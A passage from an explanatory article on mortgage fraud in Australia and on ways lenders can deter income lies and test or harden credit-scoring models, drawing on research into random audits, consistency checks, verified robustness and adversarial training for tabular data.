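Many of these loans may never go bad. The Indian Sun's press report *CBA faces police inquiry* (2026) says the loans were "reported to be performing", with repayments continuing and property as security, but it gives no default rate for the suspect loans. UNSW Business School's *Commonwealth Bank investigates suspected AI home loan fraud* also says the bank won't lose A$1 billion.

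If the report is right, a fraud detector trained on defaults would have counted these loans as good. Waiting longer might not have helped, because most liars in the running example repay. The share could be higher for mortgages, since a borrower in difficulty can often sell the house and pay off the loan. The whistleblowers and the file review exposed the suspect applications because they focused on the documents, which were already false when the bank approved the loans.

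In August 2026, AUSTRAC, Australia's financial crime agency, published the results of a larger investigation, Operation Claw, a joint analysis of data from ten major banks. AUSTRAC's *Fintel Alliance uncovers coordinated mortgage fraud across major lenders* describes potentially hundreds of millions of dollars in suspect loans, mostly for properties in Sydney. The applications involved inflated incomes, misrepresented jobs and business activity that was invented or impossible to verify. In some cases, money from abroad or from third parties paid for the property settlement and the mortgage repayments, which is another way a loan based on a false income can stay up to date.

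A lender that checked only whether such a loan was up to date would miss that it was relying on somebody whose finances it had never examined and who could stop paying at any time. The source of the money may also matter to the police. AUSTRAC found no evidence of widespread money laundering but warned that criminals could exploit the same weaknesses.

Operation Claw also found that the same brokers, accountants and law firms appeared repeatedly in suspect applications at different banks. A single bank could easily miss this pattern, because it may have only a few applications from the same accountant, and each one looks ordinary on its own. Investigators who combined the banks' data could see the pattern without knowing whether any of the borrowers had defaulted.

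AUSTRAC passed hundreds of names, including those of brokers, lawyers, accountants and companies, to the police, the tax office and regulators, according to the Australian Financial Review as cited in MPA's *AUSTRAC refers hundreds over alleged mortgage fraud*. Brokers have objected to taking the blame. Commonwealth Bank's chief executive said in November that technology and some groups of customers were also part of the problem, as Ell (2026) reports in *CBA CEO pushes back on broker blame game in mortgage fraud debate*.

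These remain suspicions, and the amounts come from different investigations that may overlap. Nobody has published how many of the suspect loans later defaulted, so the cases can't show how risky the borrowers were.

### From documents to data feeds

People forged loan documents long before AI. Mian and Sufi quote a journalist's account of a branch of the US lender Ameriquest, where staff kept scissors, tape, correction fluid and a photocopier in a break room they called the "Art Department" and used them to paste a low earner's name onto a high earner's tax form. An applicant can now produce a similar forgery at home with a text prompt.

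Better forgeries mainly weaken checks of the document itself, such as whether the monthly pay on a payslip matches the yearly salary. Once the forged figures are consistent, the lender has to compare them with a record the applicant never handled.

Banks are doing some of both. Rigby and Shackell (2026), in *Mortgage fraud*, list better automated document checks among the industry's responses, along with reviews of existing loans and of the risk from dishonest staff. *CBA fights fraud with new AI tool* (Ell, 2026) reports that Commonwealth Bank had a new AI tool against fraud by November 2026. The day after AUSTRAC's findings became public, Broker Daily's *Banking associations back ATO data sharing after AUSTRAC fraud probe* (2026) reported that Australia's two banking associations had renewed their calls for access to tax office data. They want to get it through the Consumer Data Right,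 a national scheme that lets customers ask one organisation to send their data directly to another.

With a direct feed, the applicant gives permission and the tax office sends the figure to the lender, so the applicant never has a file to edit. To make the feed show 52,000, the applicant in the running example would have to declare an extra 14,000 of income, which would cost 4,200 a year at an assumed tax rate of 30%. Faking income in a bank feed would cost less. The applicant could send about 1,170 a month to a friend, who would pay it back labelled as salary. But this takes months of preparation, needs an accomplice and leaves a record of the outgoing payments.

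### How many applications to check

Not every lender has a data feed, and phoning employers takes staff time. A lender may therefore check only some applications and rely on the risk of getting caught to deter lying. Estornell and colleagues calculate when this makes honesty the best choice for applicants. In their model, the lender first announces how it will choose whom to check. Applicants then decide what to report, and lying has no consequences unless a check exposes it. Anyone caught lying is denied the loan and also penalized.

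Let *q* be the probability of a check, *V* the value of the loan to the applicant, and *F* the penalty. An applicant who would be refused if they told the truth gets zero from honesty. Lying gives them *V* with probability 1 − *q* and costs them *F* with probability *q*, so honesty is at least as good if

*q* · *F* ≥ (1 − *q*) · *V*, which is the same as *q* ≥ *V* / (*V* + *F*).

(The researchers set *V* to 1 and call the penalty *c*, so their gain from lying is 1 − (1 + *c*)*q*.)

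Suppose getting the loan is worth 3,000 to the applicant on 38,000. A lender can't normally fine people, but getting caught may lead to a fraud record, refusals from other lenders or prosecution. Suppose the applicant values that harm at 6,000. The applicant then no longer expects to gain by lying once *q* reaches 3,000 / 9,000, or one in three. At a 10% chance of a check, the applicant still expects to gain 0.9 × 3,000 − 0.1 × 6,000 = 2,100. If the lender only refuses the loan, *F* is zero and the lender would have to check everyone.

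Estornell and colleagues prove that the best policy is to give everyone who could have gained by lying the same chance of being checked. If the lender checked stated incomes of 52,000 more often than incomes of 60,000, liars would claim 60,000. The lender shouldn't check people it would approve whatever their income, and it should always check a statement that contradicts what it already knows.

Suppose the lender approves 1,000 applications a month and can check 200 of them. It runs its model again on each application with the lowest plausible income and would still approve 400. Spreading the 200 checks over the other 600 gives each a one-in-three chance of being checked, which is just enough to deter lying. If the checks were spread over all 1,000, the chance would be 20%, and lying would still bring an expected gain of 1,200. With many self-reported fields, working out who could have gained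 from lying may be very hard (the researchers prove that the general problem is NP-hard), but with income alone it takes one extra run of the model per application.

They also show that, without any checks, a scoring rule that involves no randomness can remove the incentive to lie only by ignoring self-reported fields. The lender would have to give up using stated income, even though it is informative about honest applicants.

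The model assumes that applicants know the odds of a check and weigh them sensibly. A lender that relies on deterrence should therefore publish these odds, but keep the odds of random lending to suspects secret. An applicant who wrongly believes that nobody checks will lie anyway. Deterrence also works poorly on people using stolen identities, who expect someone else to face the consequences, and on brokers who earn a commission and leave the customer to take the penalty.

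### Different fields, different checks

Some lies are more expensive to tell than others. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti (2026), in *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever*, let the lender choose a separate rate of detection for each field. In the simplest version of their model, an applicant compares the total cost of each possible lie, which is

cost of faking the field + *p* · (*V* + *F*),

where *p* is the probability that the lender detects the lie. The applicant lies only if this is less than both the value of the loan and the cost of qualifying honestly. With the same 3,000 and 6,000 as before, and some invented costs of faking, an applicant who has no honest way to qualify gives these results:

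| How the applicant makes an income of 52,000 look real | Cost of faking | Detection probability needed to deter it |
|---|---|---|
| States it on the form | 0 | 33% |
| Uploads a forged payslip | 300 | 30% |
| Has a friend pay back money as salary | 1,500 | 17% |
| Declares it to the tax office | 4,200 | 0% |

Nobody would pay 4,200 in tax for a loan worth 3,000 to them, so the tax feed deters this lie without any checks. If AI reduces the cost of a forged payslip from 300 to nothing, the detection probability needed to deter forgery rises only from 30% to 33%. AI does more damage by making forged payslips harder to detect. If a lender's detection rate falls from 40% to 10%, it is too low to deter forgery.

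Checking can also lead applicants to improve instead of lying. In an example from Ebrahimi and Franceschetti, an applicant can get accepted by inflating their income, overstating their assets or earning a credential. Acceptance is worth 1 and getting caught is worth −1. If the lender detects 5% of lies, overstating assets lowers the applicant's expected payoff by 0.3, including the risk of getting caught, while earning the credential lowers it by 0.6, so the applicant lies. If the lender detects 40%, the same lie lowers the payoff by 1.0, so the applicant earns the credential. By their formula, detecting 20% of lies about assets and 15% of lies about income would have been enough to get this result.

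Checks sometimes accuse honest people, which is a reason not to check many more applicants than it takes to deter lying. Suppose employers' records are wrong for 1% of honest applicants. If the lender's 200 monthly checks have already deterred all the liars, they will wrongly contradict about two honest people a month and catch no one else. Doubling the checks would double the false accusations without deterring any more lying.

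The lender could get the same deterrence from fewer checks and a heavier penalty. A 5% chance of detection would be enough if the penalty were 57,000. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti show that a firm that doesn't bear the harm of false accusations prefers this combination, because checks cost it money. Someone concerned with everyone's welfare would prefer more checks and milder penalties, since an honest person accused by mistake suffers the penalty too.

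### When the source is wrong or dishonest

An official record can be out of date. The applicant who got a raise to 52,000 last month may still appear in the tax office's records at 38,000. A lender that relied on those records alone would conclude that the applicant lied about the raise, although recent payroll data would confirm it. Tax records can also understate income because some people hide it from the tax office. Jiang and colleagues mention this as one reason self-employed borrowers avoid documenting their incomes. A lender should ask the applicant about a mismatch before making an accusation.

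A source can also take part in the fraud. *NAB investigation reveals involvement of accountants in major loan fraud* (Brownlee, 2026) reports that NAB referred several parties to the authorities over an alleged loan fraud syndicate, and that accountants were among those involved. Lenders often rely on accountants to confirm the income of self-employed applicants. If a friend of the applicant sets up a sham company, the friend will confirm 52,000 as well when the lender phones the employer. An insider at the bank can bypass the checks entirely, and one of the two people the Commonwealth Bank whistleblowers accused worked there.

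Using several sources helps only if they are independent. Suppose fraudsters control each of three sources, the employer, the accountant and the salary deposits, in 10% of cases. All three will support a false income in 1 in 1,000 cases if the sources are unrelated, but in 1 in 10 if the same group always supplies all three. The repeated names that Operation Claw found are a warning that one group may be supplying several sources. A tax record is useful partly because a sham employer doesn't control it.

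Better sources don't help the lender catch an applicant who games the model with true information, like the one with the post office box in a wealthier district. The mistake is in how the model uses the address, so the lender can find it only by examining the model.

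## Testing the model instead of the applicant

A lender can look for faults in its model, such as too much weight on a postal address, before anyone applies. It runs the model on made-up applications, so it doesn't need to know whether anyone repaid. It can check whether the model's answers contradict each other, or measure how much the estimated risk of default shifts after a change an applicant could easily make, and retrain the model if the results are bad. But a model can pass these tests and still approve people who won't repay.

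### Answers that can't all be right

Suppose a lender uses one model to estimate the probability of default within 12 months and another to estimate it within 24. For the same applicant and the same loan, the 12-month model gives 14% and the 24-month model gives 12%. Anyone who defaults within 12 months has also defaulted within 24, so the risk over 24 months can't be lower. The lender therefore knows on the day of the decision that at least one estimate is wrong, but not which one.

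Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, built a general test on this kind of reasoning. The tester needs a relation *P* between inputs that guarantees a relation *Q* between their true labels. A model *f* is consistent if, for all inputs,

*P*(*x*<sub>1</sub>, *x*<sub>2</sub>, …) ⟹ *Q*(*f*(*x*<sub>1</sub>), *f*(*x*<sub>2</sub>), …).

In the example, *P* means that both questions concern the same loan and the longer window contains the shorter one. *Q* means that the probability for the longer window is at least as high. A single violation proves an error, but passing is only weak evidence that the estimates are right. If the two models gave estimates of 3% and 4% for the liar who earns 38,000, the answers would be consistent, but the 24-month estimate would still be a third of the real risk.

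Few rules in lending are this strict. Of two applicants who differ only in income, the richer one may still default while the poorer one repays. The rule "more income, less default" therefore holds at best for probabilities, and it rests on economics, not logic. The lender also has to compare rows on the same loan terms, because a higher interest rate can itself cause a default. Fluri and colleagues note that their method doesn't directly apply to predictions that influence what they predict.

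Software engineers use a similar approach, called metamorphic testing, on programs whose individual outputs nobody can check. *Metamorphic Testing for Clinical ML Models* (2026) proposes it for models that predict, for example, whether an intensive-care patient will die in hospital. A typical rule is

*f*(*φ*(*x*)) ≥ *f*(*x*) − *ε*,

where *φ* makes the patient in record *x* ten years older and *ε* is a small tolerance. The model breaks the rule if ageing the patient lowers the estimated risk by more than *ε*. A lender could similarly add 5,000 of debt to each of last month's applications and list the cases in which the estimated risk fell.

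Some of those cases would be false alarms. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025) checked 967 apparent violations by hand and judged 62% of them to be real faults. Some of the false alarms probably came from questions with more than one right answer. Tests with known labels found more faults overall, but the metamorphic tests found some that the labelled tests missed.

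### Forecasts and bail decisions

Fluri and colleagues tried their method on two language models, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4, both now obsolete. They collected 380 questions about the future, largely from an existing data set, and asked the models 1,220 versions of them. Nobody could yet answer most of these questions. The researchers scored each inconsistency from 0 to 1 and called it strong if the score exceeded 0.2.

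| Rule | Strong violations, GPT-3.5-turbo | Strong violations, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| The chances that an event will and won't happen add up to 1 | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Rewording a question doesn't change the answer | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Forecasts for successive years move in the only possible direction (a world record can't get worse) | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Conditional probabilities obey Bayes' rule | 68.6% | 58.8% |

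Language models can give different answers to the same question. The researchers repeated questions word for word and found that this randomness explained less than a fifth of the strong violations. GPT-4 did better than its predecessor on every rule, though only slightly better on Bayes' rule.

Their bail experiment is closer to lending because it used records with only a few fields. They took 1,560 real suspects, made ten variants of each with a clearly better or clearly worse criminal record, and asked GPT-3.5-turbo whether each should get bail. For 78 suspects, or 5%, the model denied bail on the real record but approved it on a worse one. The researchers suggest that violations were rarer than in forecasting because a model can apply simple rules to so few fields. Many credit models can probably do the same, so passing this test is only limited evidence that a lender's model is reliable.

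A lender should concentrate its tests on the fields its model relies on most, because random tests can miss failures. Another model in the study predicted whether a court case involved a human rights violation. Rewording a randomly chosen fact rarely changed its prediction, but rewording the fact it weighted most heavily flipped half of its "no violation" predictions. Even Leela Chess Zero, a chess program far stronger than any person, sometimes gave very different evaluations of the same position after the board was rotated. Such failures were rare, and a search designed to provoke them found up to nine times as many as random testing.

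### Does consistency mean accuracy?

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, repeated the forecasting tests on newer models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-preview. They used ten logical rules and measured each violation by the profit that a trader could guarantee by betting against the forecasts. If a model gives an event probability *p* and its opposite probability *q*, the violation is

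*V* = −2 ln[√(*p*(1 − *q*)) + √((1 − *p*)*q*)].

This measure is zero when *p* and *q* add up to 1, and the researchers counted any value of 0.01 or more as a failure. It is stricter for probabilities near 0 and 1, which suits lending. For example, a model that gives a 50% chance of default and a 44% chance of repayment scores about 0.004 and passes. One that gives 4% and 90% scores about 0.015 and fails, although both pairs add up to 94%.

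The more consistent models also forecast more accurately on questions whose answers the researchers knew. The correlation between consistency and accuracy was above 0.9 for some rules, especially one about conditional probabilities, while other rules were nearly uninformative. Consistency checks might therefore help a lender choose between models before any outcomes arrive. But the study compared language models of very different ability, and credit models trained on the same old loans may differ too little for the correlation to help.

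The correlation also doesn't mean that making a model more consistent makes it more accurate. When Paleka and colleagues adjusted a model's forecasts to remove contradictions, the forecasts became more consistent on the rules used for the adjustment, but not on other rules, and they became no more accurate. Earlier, Fluri and colleagues had told GPT-4 to consider each question together with its opposite. Strong violations of the first rule in the table fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but rewording a question caused strong violations in 17.3% of cases, up from 12.5%. If developers train a model to pass particular checks, its results on those checks are probably weaker evidence of its accuracy.

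Paleka and colleagues have also published 3,000 checks on questions that resolve in 2028. Anyone can score a model on these checks now and compare the score with the model's accuracy once the questions resolve. A lender could do something similar with this month's loans.

### Rules proved for every possible row

Testing can find violations but can't prove that there are none. In *Learning Security Classifiers with Verified Global Robustness Properties*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2021) trained models that provably obey certain rules for every possible input. Most earlier work checked rules only for small changes to the rows in a test set, which is a weakness if attackers can send rows unlike any in that set.

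Their models detected spam accounts on Twitter, spam links, and websites that secretly use visitors' computers to mine cryptocurrency. The table adapts their five properties to loans. A low-cost field is one an attacker can change with almost no effort or money.

| Property | What it guarantees | A version for loans |
|---|---|---|
| Monotonicity | Raising one field never lowers the score | More missed payments never reduce the estimated risk |
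| Stability | Changing one field moves the score by at most *c* | Stated income alone can move the score only so far |
| High confidence | Changing low-cost fields can't overturn a verdict the model is very sure of | No lie on the form can turn a clear refusal into an approval |
| Redundancy | Overturning such a verdict takes changes in several groups of low-cost fields | The applicant would have to lie about both income and expenses |
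| Small neighbourhood | Small changes to any number of fields have a limited effect | Rounding every figure in one's favour gains little |

To enforce a property, the researchers repeat these steps:

1. Add a small decision tree to the model to make it more accurate.
2. Ask a solver to find two inputs that together violate the property.
3. If it finds a pair, add a constraint that rules out this violation, and retrain.
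4. Continue until the solver proves that no such pair exists, then add the next tree.

In one example, the solver found that the model scored a website with three background tasks as less suspicious than an otherwise identical one with a single task. The retrained model had to score the first site as at least as suspicious as the second. The procedure always ends, but sometimes without finding a model that has all the required properties.

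The guarantees cost some accuracy. These are the results for spam accounts:

| Property enforced | Spam accounts caught | Genuine accounts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.0% | 2.3% |
| Monotonicity | 83.2% | 3.2% |
| Stability | 86.0% | 2.1% |
| High confidence | 86.1% | 2.6% |
| Redundancy | 85.5% | 3.2% |
| Small neighbourhood | 83.9% | 2.5% |
| All five | 81.6% | 2.4% |

Models with guarantees also take longer to train. An ordinary model took about a minute, while the typical spam-account model with guarantees took 29 hours. A lender that retrains once a year could accept that delay.

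Chen and colleagues didn't test credit models, but Koklev (2025), in *What's the Price of Monotonicity?*, measured how much monotonicity constraints reduce AUC (how well a model ranks borrowers) on five credit data sets. Koklev constrained a field only if its effect on default had a clear direction. The relative loss in AUC ranged from almost nothing to about 2.9%. It was typically below 0.2% on large data sets and highest on smaller ones with many constrained fields. Popular software can enforce monotonicity directly in models that add up many small decision trees.

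### Why monotonicity permits the lie and a cap limits it

In the running example, monotonicity requires the estimated risk to stay the same or fall as income rises. Estimates of 12% at an income of 38,000 and 4% at 52,000 satisfy this rule, so it doesn't stop the lie from working. The rule even helps the liar slightly, because it guarantees that overstating income never raises the estimated risk.

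Chen and colleagues avoided this problem by considering what it costs to change a field. They required the spam score to fall as an account gained followers, partly because attackers have to pay for followers. They found that accounts with more followers sold for higher prices on an underground forum. A loan applicant can type a higher income for free, so the same reasoning doesn't support rewarding unverified income.

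The stability property does limit the lie. Suppose the lender measures scores in log-odds, ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), where *p* is the estimated probability of default. The estimates of 12%, 8% and 4% correspond to scores of −1.99, −2.44 and −3.18. The lie moves the score by 1.19, although 0.45 would be enough to reach the cut-off. If the lender caps the effect of unverified income at 0.4, a lie about income can achieve only this:

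| Estimate with the true income | Lowest estimate the lie can produce | Can the lie get the loan? |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 14.4% | No |
| 12% | 8.4% | No |
| 10% | 6.9% | Yes |

The cap protects the lender from lies by applicants whose truthful estimate is above about 11.5%. Applicants nearer the cut-off can still get a loan by lying. The lender also has to check the estimates after retraining, because a model that can no longer give 12% and 4% might give 9.5% and 6.6% instead. Those estimates are within the cap, but they let the original lie succeed again.

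The effects of unverified fields add up. If stated expenses have their own cap of 0.4, lying about both fields can move the score by 0.8, which lowers the applicant's predicted default risk from 12% to 5.8%. The lender should therefore cap the combined effect of all the fields an applicant can easily misstate.

A cap also limits the effect of the post office box, which a call to the employer cannot do. The new postal address lowered the estimate from 12% to 7%, a change of 0.59 in the score. If the address could change the score by at most 0.4, the estimate would fall only to 8.4%, and the lender would refuse the loan.

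The cap hurts some honest applicants. If the model still gives 12% at 38,000, it must give at least 8.4% to someone who truthfully states 52,000, so the lender refuses a person with a 4% risk. The lender could avoid some of these refusals by using separate fields for stated and verified income and applying the cap only to stated income. The applicant with the raise would then get the loan after sending in payroll data, but someone who really earns 52,000 and can't prove it would still be refused.

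### Making the lie unprofitable

In *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2023) argue that defenders should set the size of the cap by considering what an attack costs and earns, not whether anyone would notice it. Changing a transaction from $200 to $2,000 is conspicuous, but the fraudster still succeeds if the bank accepts it.

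They describe two kinds of attacker. Let *h* be the model's decision, *y* the label of the original row *x*, and *c*(*x*, *x\**) the cost of changing *x* into *x\**. A cost-bounded attacker has a fixed budget *ε* and looks for a feasible row that satisfies

*h*(*x\**) ≠ *y* and *c*(*x*, *x\**) ≤ *ε*.

A utility-bounded attacker cares about profit. If *g*(*x\**) is the gain from a successful attack, the profit, or utility, is

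*u*(*x\**) = *g*(*x\**) − *c*(*x*, *x\**),

and the attacker goes ahead only if this is at least some minimum *τ*. When the gain doesn't depend on which lie the applicant picks, this amounts to a separate budget for each applicant, *g*(*x*) − *τ*. People who want more valuable loans will spend more on getting them.

The earlier invented costs of making an income of 52,000 look real show the difference:

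| Method | Cost | Profit if the loan is worth 3,000 to the applicant | Profit if it is worth 30,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| State it on the form | 0 | 3,000 | 30,000 |
| Upload a forged payslip | 300 | 2,700 | 29,700 |
| Have a friend pay back money as salary | 1,500 | 1,500 | 28,500 |
| Declare it to the tax office | 4,200 | −1,200 | 25,800 |

A lender that assumed a budget of 4,000 for everyone would consider the tax record safe for both loans, when it is safe only for the smaller one. (The figures leave out the risk of getting caught, which Kireev and colleagues suggest subtracting from the gain.)

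Their definition counts a change as an attack if it is feasible, affordable and gets the attacker what they want, whether or not it preserves the true label. This is sensible for a lie, since the lender's own rule would have refused the loan had the applicant told the truth. But the definition also covers an applicant who pays off a credit card to qualify, which the lender should welcome. It therefore works only if the lender decides separately which changes it wants to discourage.

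They tested it on HomeCredit, a data set of about 300,000 people who applied for home loans, and assumed that applicants could manipulate 28 of the 33 fields. At each step, their attack made the change that moved the model's score most relative to its cost. Against undefended models, it earned an average of $400,000 to $600,000 per successful application. To get profits this large, they presumably counted the whole loan as the applicant's gain, which makes sense for someone who never intends to repay, but someone who does intend to repay gains much less.

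The safest defence is to ignore every field that applicants can change. On the HomeCredit dataset, this reduced accuracy from 68.0% to 55.6%, not far above the 50.1% from random guessing. On the Twitter bot dataset, accuracy fell only from 77.5% to 77.3%. A lender can run the same comparison on its old loans to measure how much its model depends on fields applicants can change.

The alternative was adversarial training, which adds altered rows to the training data with their original labels. After training against attackers who all had the same budget, profit-seeking attackers did almost as well as before, and with one setting their profits rose. Training against profit-seeking attackers worked better. Even a version that tolerated profits of up to a million reduced the attackers' success rate by 40% without reducing accuracy. So a lender that doesn't know how its applicants think should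 probably give its most valuable loans the most protection.

### Training a credit model on altered loans

In September 2026, Niewzwaag and colleagues tested adversarial training on their Lending Club loans with four kinds of alteration. FGSM makes a single change in the direction that most affects the model, and PGD does the same in 40 small steps. DeepFool looks for the smallest change that flips the decision. Salt-and-pepper noise sets some fields to their lowest or highest values at random, which resembles bad data more than a planned attack. For each defended model, altered loans made up 20% of the training data.

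The table shows the AUC of their transformer. FGSM and PGD share a column because their results were identical to three decimal places.

| Training data | Unaltered test loans | FGSM or PGD | DeepFool | Salt-and-pepper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered loans only | 0.905 | 0.868 | 0.856 | 0.864 |
| With FGSM | 0.901 | 0.980 | 0.894 | 0.858 |
| With DeepFool | 0.903 | 0.894 | 0.907 | 0.864 |
| With salt-and-pepper | 0.904 | 0.864 | 0.853 | 0.879 |
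| With a mixture | 0.903 | 0.979 | 0.917 | 0.875 |

Training on one kind of alteration helped most against the same kind. FGSM training didn't help against salt-and-pepper noise. Training on a mixture of alterations gave the most balanced protection and barely affected performance on unaltered loans. The ordinary transformer caught 76% of defaults on unaltered loans but only 51% after DeepFool altered them, and mixed training brought this back to 76%. The general pattern was the same on loans from Prosper, another US lending platform.

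The 0.980 looks too good, because it means the model predicted default much better on altered applications than on honest ones. The researchers explain that FGSM and PGD shift the fields by a fixed amount, which the model learns to recognise. Their figures also suggest that these attacks altered only applications for loans that had gone bad, since the share of repaid loans classified correctly was exactly the same with and without them. If so, the model could predict default by detecting the alteration. A real lender wouldn't have this clue, because in the running example 88 out of 100 liars repay and each can choose their own false income.

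A model that has learned to recognise large changes may also miss a modest lie. FGSM and PGD could change a field by up to a tenth of its range. If incomes in the data ran from zero to a million, that would be 100,000, compared with 14,000 in the running example. Training cannot teach the model to distinguish the liar from the applicant who got the raise, because their rows are identical.

Melo, Bravo and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial training for tabular data with attack propagation*, used more realistic alterations for credit card fraud. They asked fraud experts how hard each change would be and scored the difficulty from 0 to 100. Faking a location scored 4, and switching to a different stolen card scored 49. They altered the raw transaction and then updated the fields that the bank calculates from it, such as how much the card had spent in the past hour. A lender could update the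 ratio of debt to income in the same way.

On about 34 million online transactions, their training prevented a drop in performance of about 30% under moderate attacks, but it reduced performance by between 4% and 7% when nobody attacked. Whether the training is worthwhile depends on how often people attack, so a lender should estimate how many of its applicants lie before using it.

### Models that learn from a table of examples

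A tabular foundation model has learned from many synthetic tables before a lender uses it. The lender gives it a new application and a few thousand old loans with known outcomes, called the context, and the model predicts the new loan's outcome without further training. *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues, 2025) tested two of these models, TabPFNv2 and TabICL, on Lending Club data, using an attack that kept altered rows within the domain constraints.

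They compared ordinary adversarial training, which changes the model's internal weights, with a defence that kept the weights fixed and replaced loans in the context with altered versions that kept their original outcomes. Under attack, the second defence raised the share of bad loans that TabPFNv2 caught from 9.0% to 41.2%, while adversarial training raised it only to 12.0%. The table gives the results of the better defence for the two foundation models and of adversarial training for three conventional neural networks.

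| Model | Bad loans caught, no attack | Under attack | After defence, no attack | After defence, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFNv2 | 59.7% | 9.0% | 60.4% | 41.2% |
| TabICL | 59.6% | 10.2% | 60.3% | 39.6% |
| TabTransformer | 70.2% | 5.6% | 74.5% | 69.9% |
| STG | 66.0% | 52.6% | 16.7% | 13.4% |
| TabNet | 67.5% | 0.3% | 0% | 0% |

TabTransformer, a conventional model, was the best defended, but the same kind of training ruined STG and TabNet. The foundation models' results fell between these extremes. The table doesn't show how many good borrowers each model wrongly flagged, and a model can catch more bad loans by flagging more people. Even without an attack, only about a third of the loans that the foundation models flagged had gone bad.

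Keeping the context secret helps somewhat but isn't reliable protection. An attacker who knew the exact context could reduce the share of bad loans that TabPFNv2 caught to 9.2%, while one who knew only a tenth of it could reduce the share to 46.0%. But altered rows designed to fool VIME, a different kind of model, reduced the share to 9.9%, so an attacker may not need the lender's model or its context.

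### Consistent, stable and wrong

A model that estimated a 5% risk for every applicant would do very well on most of these tests. Its estimates would always be consistent with respect to income and debt, no alteration could change them, and nobody would gain by lying. It would also approve everyone, including the truthful applicant on 38,000 with a 12% risk. TabNet had a similar fault after its training. It detected no bad loans even without the attack, so the attack couldn't reduce the number it detected.

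A monotonicity check can also miss less obvious errors. *Measuring Learned Monotone Temporal Aggregation at Matched Admissibility* (2026) points out that monotonicity protects borrowers from a worse score when they reduce their debts, but doesn't make the estimated probabilities accurate or the error rates similar across groups. A monotone model could overestimate every self-employed person's risk by the same amount without breaking the rule. To detect this, the lender would need outcomes for self-employed borrowers, including some it would normally refuse.

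A lender that only makes its model less sensitive will also stop rewarding people who become better risks. To guard against this, it can also test whether the model responds when it should. For example, the estimated default risk should fall after a verified raise and stay about the same after a change of postal address. The lender can run both tests before repayment outcomes are known, but it can't decide how far the estimate should fall after a raise until it knows how people who got raises repaid.
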